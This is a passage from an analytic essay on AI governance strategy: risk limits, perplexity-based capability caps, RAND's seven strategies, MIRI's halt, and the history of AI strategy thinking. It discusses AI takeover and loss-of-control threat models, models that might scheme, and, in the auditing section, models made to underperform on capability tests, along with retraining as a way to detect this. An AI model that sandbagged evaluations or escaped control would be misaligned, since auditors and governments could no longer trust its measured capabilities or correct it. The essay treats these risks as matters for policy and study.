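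The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best rule if governments can carry it out well, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. But a limit of 1% a month for each company may be too high. In the project's example, assessors estimate a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and want to reduce it to about 40%. If each of three companies creates a 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months, and the period in the example lasts 18 months even at full speed. If the rule stretched that period to two and a half years, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6%. Nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a few percentage points, let alone a fraction of one.

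Opponents of domestic limits say China would win. The group estimates that American models are 4–8 months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from them. The United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. So domestic rules could gain about a year, which is enough to improve security and test inspection methods but far less than Plan A's decade.

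The forecasters all wanted strict limits in place by the time the Automated Coder arrived. In August, their median forecasts for its arrival fell between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether the limits should start immediately, but all supported a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to public safety research.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

Companies could also agree on limits among themselves if they had a common measure of how capable their models were. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, who holds that post, proposed perplexity as the measure in November 2026. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin,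 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. If *L* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, then

perplexity = e^*L*

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement might forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity on a chosen set of texts until they have the right safeguards.

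Perplexity has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It usually falls smoothly as developers improve a model's basic training, and a company can check it during training. But it is a poor measure of later gains, because reinforcement learning can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

Kaplan made this objection in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is the most serious, because a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more dangerous through reinforcement learning, which the limit didn't cover. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

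The AI Futures Project would instead use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and keep some of its tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. A company might still make its models underperform, so auditors would also need to retrain the models on the tested skills and see whether their scores jumped. The auditors would need access to unreleased models and would probably have to work inside the companies, as METR's staff have done at Anthropic.

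## What the proposals share, where they part, and how they differ from earlier AI strategy

Limits on perplexity or on chips are worth designing only if companies and governments might accept them. Aschenbrenner expects no such agreement until one side has won the race, while MIRI thinks nothing short of one will keep people alive. Behind disputes like this lie a few beliefs about AI and about states, and in September 2026 RAND published a paper that picks out five of them, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the newsletter that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes, summarises them. Put as questions, they are:

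- How near is the point at which AI becomes so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits?
- Can people and advanced AI systems live together in a stable way?
- Can people cooperate to restrain AI development?
- Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others?
- Can a government suppress AI programmes, at home or abroad, by controlling the technology?

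Takeoff speed changes the answers to several of these questions. If one country is six months ahead and automated research makes progress eight times as fast as today, its lead equals four years of work at today's pace, provided its rival can't copy the results. A fast takeoff therefore makes a decisive lead more plausible and leaves less time to find and stop a secret programme.

### What each position assumes

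Few of these plans address all six questions directly, so some entries below are inferences from what a plan would need in order to work.

| Position | Is danger near? | Can people live with advanced AI? | Can states hold back? | Can one actor win outright? | Can states suppress a programme? | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | Yes, by about 2030 | Yes, control is solvable | Not until the US has won | Yes | Mainly after winning | About a year |
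| Deterrence by sabotage | Yes, once AI research is automated | Perhaps, with more time | Yes, under threat | Yes, or leaders will think so | Yes, for now | Months to years |
| Riding out the race | War over AI is the nearer danger | Probably | From attacking each other | Unlikely | No | Gradual |
| AI as normal technology | No | Yes, with ordinary oversight | Not for long | No | No | Decades |
| Broad preparation | Quite possibly | Probably | On some issues, if they agree early | Yes, even a small group | Not essential to the plan | A century of progress in a decade |
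| Company plan for crunch time | Yes, by 2027 or 2028 | If models can't scheme successfully | For about three months | Not essential to the plan | Not essential to the plan | Fast |
| Plan A | Yes | Yes, once AI has helped to solve alignment | Yes, with inspections | Yes | Yes, by prior consent | About a year without a deal |
| Complete halt | Yes, within years or decades | Not with present methods | Yes, given the political will | Perhaps, but the AI would be the winner | Yes, by controlling chips | Under a decade, perhaps much less |

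"Riding out the race" refers to the proposals by Mazarr and by Frelinger and Mueller to make AI infrastructure hard to destroy, so that nobody gains by attacking it.

The positions share a goal. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose that any good outcome needs a world in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival states to build it. Aschenbrenner and MIRI could probably both agree to that. They would still disagree about what to do next year, because Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would provide the stability and MIRI thinks the race to victory would kill everyone.

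### Which change of belief would change the plan

| A reader who favours | might move to | after coming to believe that |
|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Broad preparation | Automated research can transform the world without decades of slow feedback from it |
| A US government project | Riding out the race | Even superintelligence won't let one state dominate another |
| A US government project | Plan A | The winner would probably lose control of its AI |
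| Deterrence by sabotage | Plan A | Inspectors could verify a deal |
| Plan A | A company plan for crunch time | The United States and China won't agree in time |
| Plan A | A complete halt | A shutdown could hold for decades |
| A complete halt | A US government project | Superintelligence is fairly easy to control |

The first row concerns what the AI Futures Project describes as its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor: whether AI will, within two to ten years, enter a loop of self-improvement that makes it capable enough to overturn the pair's arguments about what AI can't do. Narayanan already accepts that such a loop could begin soon, but it would change his mind only if it also overcame obstacles outside the laboratory. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* applies similar reasoning to national security. It treats competition with China as a marathon to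 spread AI through the economy, which a country could lose even if it built AGI first.

Short timelines also don't settle whether the first country to build AGI would dominate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, but still doubts that it would. That country would have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and for some tasks AGI might cost more than the alternatives. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* makes a similar point, that a state can win the race and gain nothing unless it has a theory of how its lead will bring profit or victory. Neither argument rules out an exceptional system that plans how to turn its own abilities into power. But anyone who claims that the first country would dominate has to explain how. In the war games described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players gave more aggressive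 advice when they believed in a first-mover advantage.

The rows about control matter most, because there is no reason to race to superintelligence if the chance of controlling it is low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda, assumes that China getting superintelligence first would be about as bad as the United States getting it first, since a misaligned system would kill everyone whoever built it. It lists this among the assumptions that would change its conclusions if they were wrong. It also rates the risks of four courses of action.

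| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The top row describes a halt that works, because MIRI counts the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback. Any comparison of the courses therefore also has to account for the chance that governments try for a halt and fail. Critics quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* say that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Their objection applies to a moratorium by the United States alone, whereas MIRI is asking for one that covers both the United States and China.

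One disagreement between supporters of Plan A and supporters of a halt is about values more than facts. Plan A ends with governments giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every plan he knows for building superintelligence either ends with AI systems in charge, ends in something worse, or would soon fail. The only alternative he sees is not to build it. Someone could accept Plan A's estimates about chips, China and alignment and still choose a halt because they don't want any AI, even a benevolent one, to govern them.

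### RAND's seven strategies, and how long each stays available

RAND groups the possible American strategies into three families. Dominance, Co-Development and Preparedness aim for coexistence with AI. Moratorium, Deterrence and Continuity of Society aim to prevent dangerous AI or survive it. Acceleration is the third family on its own. In the table below, the middle column follows Clark's summary, and the last column is an inference from what each strategy depends on.

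| Strategy | What the United States does | When the option expires |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Leads AI development and suppresses other programmes | When a rival catches up or can protect its programme |
| Co-Development | Leads a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute and shared control | When one member thinks it can win alone |
| Preparedness | Relies on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation, incident reports and the capacity to recover | Gradually, since half-finished defences still help |
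| Moratorium | Seeks a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | When dangerous training fits on hardware that inspectors can't find |
| Deterrence | Halts its own frontier work and stops foreign programmes, by destroying them if necessary | When foreign programmes can hide or survive an attack |
| Continuity of Society | Builds scattered, self-sufficient settlements protected against AI | When too little time is left to build them |
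| Acceleration | Relies on markets and rapid iteration to make AI safe | Not before the other options do, since it needs no preparation |

RAND's Deterrence goes further than MAIM, because the United States would give up its own frontier development as well as threatening everyone else's.

RAND recommends "Freedom of Action" instead of choosing one of the seven. This means spending money now so that a later government can still choose. The United States would invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human control, learn to monitor compute and verify agreements, overhaul its security agencies, prepare emergency plans, and give decision-makers better information. An earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), took a similar approach. It set out six model strategies and then recommended "no-regret" steps that would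 be useful under any of them.

This advice is sensible if leaders will learn the answers to RAND's questions in time to act on them, but with short timelines they may not. The equipment for monitoring data centres needs another year or two of engineering. If work started in January 2027, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029, after the date when the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors could verify only that chips were switched off. Overhauling the security agencies would probably take even longer.

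Verification could also stop working before anyone uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous training run takes a million chips today and that inspectors can reliably find any cluster larger than 10,000. The run could escape notice once algorithms became 100 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that takes a little over four years. If automated research makes algorithmic progress three times as fast, efficiency grows 27-fold a year and it takes about 17 months. Automated research is also the development most likely to persuade governments that they need a moratorium, and it would shorten the time in which they could enforce one.

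Some options also exclude others. Fortified data centres suit a strategy of riding out the race but ruin a strategy of deterrence. Strict secrecy helps Dominance, while Plan A requires companies to publish their research. Even a successful pause reduces later options if chip production continues. Forethought points out that, over time, more companies and countries would gain the compute and software for a very fast intelligence explosion, so a government trying to restart the pause after it broke down would have more projects to stop. A president can study all seven strategies for years but has to decide fairly soon what to build and where, and those decisions can rule some strategies out.

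Waiting therefore favours Acceleration, which Clark thinks best describes current American strategy. He works for one of the companies accelerating AI development, though he concludes that the government should spend much more on safety. The easiest way to keep options open for longer may be diplomacy. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which would save some months if either side later wanted a deal.

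A leading developer's head start can also be used only for a limited time. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says the best way to use it is "burning the lead". If there is no global pause, the companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as they were ahead of the rest, use their almost superintelligent systems for alignment research, and release the result just before the others caught up. He argues that campaigners who want these companies to stop at once, whatever their rivals do, would give up this fallback for almost no benefit.

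Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. For a rough comparison, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% in a race and the chance of a deal is 10%. A campaign that raises the chance of a deal to 12% lowers the overall risk by 0.02 × 35, or 0.7 percentage points. Preparations that lower the risk in a race from 50% to 49% reduce the overall risk by 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 points. On these numbers, neither kind of work is clearly better, and a campaign for a deal that made the race two points more dangerous would do more harm than good.

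Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions. Anthropic's six-week delay, which came four weeks after Irving's post, had several of these features. Whether rivals respond to it will be better evidence than either argument.

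### Small secret projects and visible companies

Before 2024 many people in AI strategy worked from different assumptions, though their texts varied more than later summaries suggest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he couldn't rule out a lone hacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the possibility of a small team seriously, and in 2008 he debated it at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. If a few people with ordinary computers could build AI, governments would have little to inspect or bomb. In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky dismissed strategies that needed everyone's cooperation as unworkable.

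Today's frontier models come from a few well-known companies whose data centres can be photographed by satellite. That explains much of the new interest in treaties and sabotage, and helps explain how Yudkowsky came to campaign for a worldwide halt, which would need the cooperation only of the countries that make and own the chips. Better algorithms could still let small, unknown groups build such models, as earlier AI strategy assumed.

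### Decades to build a field

In the surveys of AI researchers that Bostrom combined, the median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2040. With that much time, it made sense to recruit people and ask broad questions. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, divides the subject into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance, and lists far more questions than researchers at the time could answer.

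People who now expect automated research in a year or two have little use for a programme of that length. But they depend on what the slower strategy produced. Dafoe's group at Oxford grew into GovAI, whose analysts were able to compare Anthropic's old and new policies soon after the change. If everyone in 2018 had worked only on projects that would produce results by 2020, fewer people would have been ready for 2026.

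### Solving alignment first, or with AI's help

The strongest version of "theory first" came from MIRI. In their 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein sought a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, so that developers would understand a highly intelligent system before they built one. Hobbhahn and most AI companies now hope instead that roughly human-level AI will do most of the alignment research.

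This change came partly from impatience and partly from language models that could do useful work, but the idea is older. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems should argue before a human judge, so that each would expose the other's errors. By 2022 OpenAI had adopted a plan of this general kind. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but strongly approved of OpenAI publishing its plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. The disagreement has hardly changed since. Shorter timelines strengthen both sides, because they leave human theorists less time to finish and developers less time to learn whether their AI helpers are trustworthy.

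Slowing down AI development now has a larger place in AI strategy than it once did. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things that make advanced AI safer to develop: progress on safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high. Alexander recalls that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely, so they prepared to make the best of a race. ChatGPT then alerted the public, and it began to seem that governments might attempt restraint.

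### When states were expected to arrive

In practice, early AI strategy focused on developers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first.

Theorists had expected more from governments. Bostrom thought a state would probably nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to takeoff, and that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it. These ideas anticipated, in rough form, Aschenbrenner's forecast and MAIM by a decade. Dafoe's agenda discussed treaties as a way to end a race. Officials' own interest in AI strategy is newer than the idea that states would matter.

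In 2021, before ChatGPT, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for tighter chip export controls and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Four years later Schmidt co-wrote the proposal for MAIM. Governments still depend on the companies, however. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the frontier laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what models can do, which makes them indispensable partners for governments and increasingly rivals in power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how awkward it can be for a company to be both.

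### What carried over

The feedback loop is older than any of these texts. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom wrote the idea as

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. When AI does the work, each improvement adds to optimisation power, but recalcitrance also rises as the easy gains run out. Davidson and Houlden's *r* quantifies the balance between these two effects, using data that Bostrom largely lacked.

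Some of the earlier advice also survived. In his last chapter, "Crunch time", Bostrom suggested leaving many of philosophy's eternal questions to wiser successors and concentrating on bringing such successors about. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise ask what can wait for superintelligence, but they apply the test to a much longer list of problems.

The fear of races has changed least. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could each move faster by taking less care. More teams and more hostility between them could raise the danger, and so could information about how the teams compared. Teams that know they are in a close contest have more reason to cut corners than teams that can't see their rivals' progress.

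That result casts some doubt on proposals that begin with openness. Plan A combines openness with limits and a threat against cheats, neither of which the teams in the model had. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed figures on their own progress before they had agreed on any limits.
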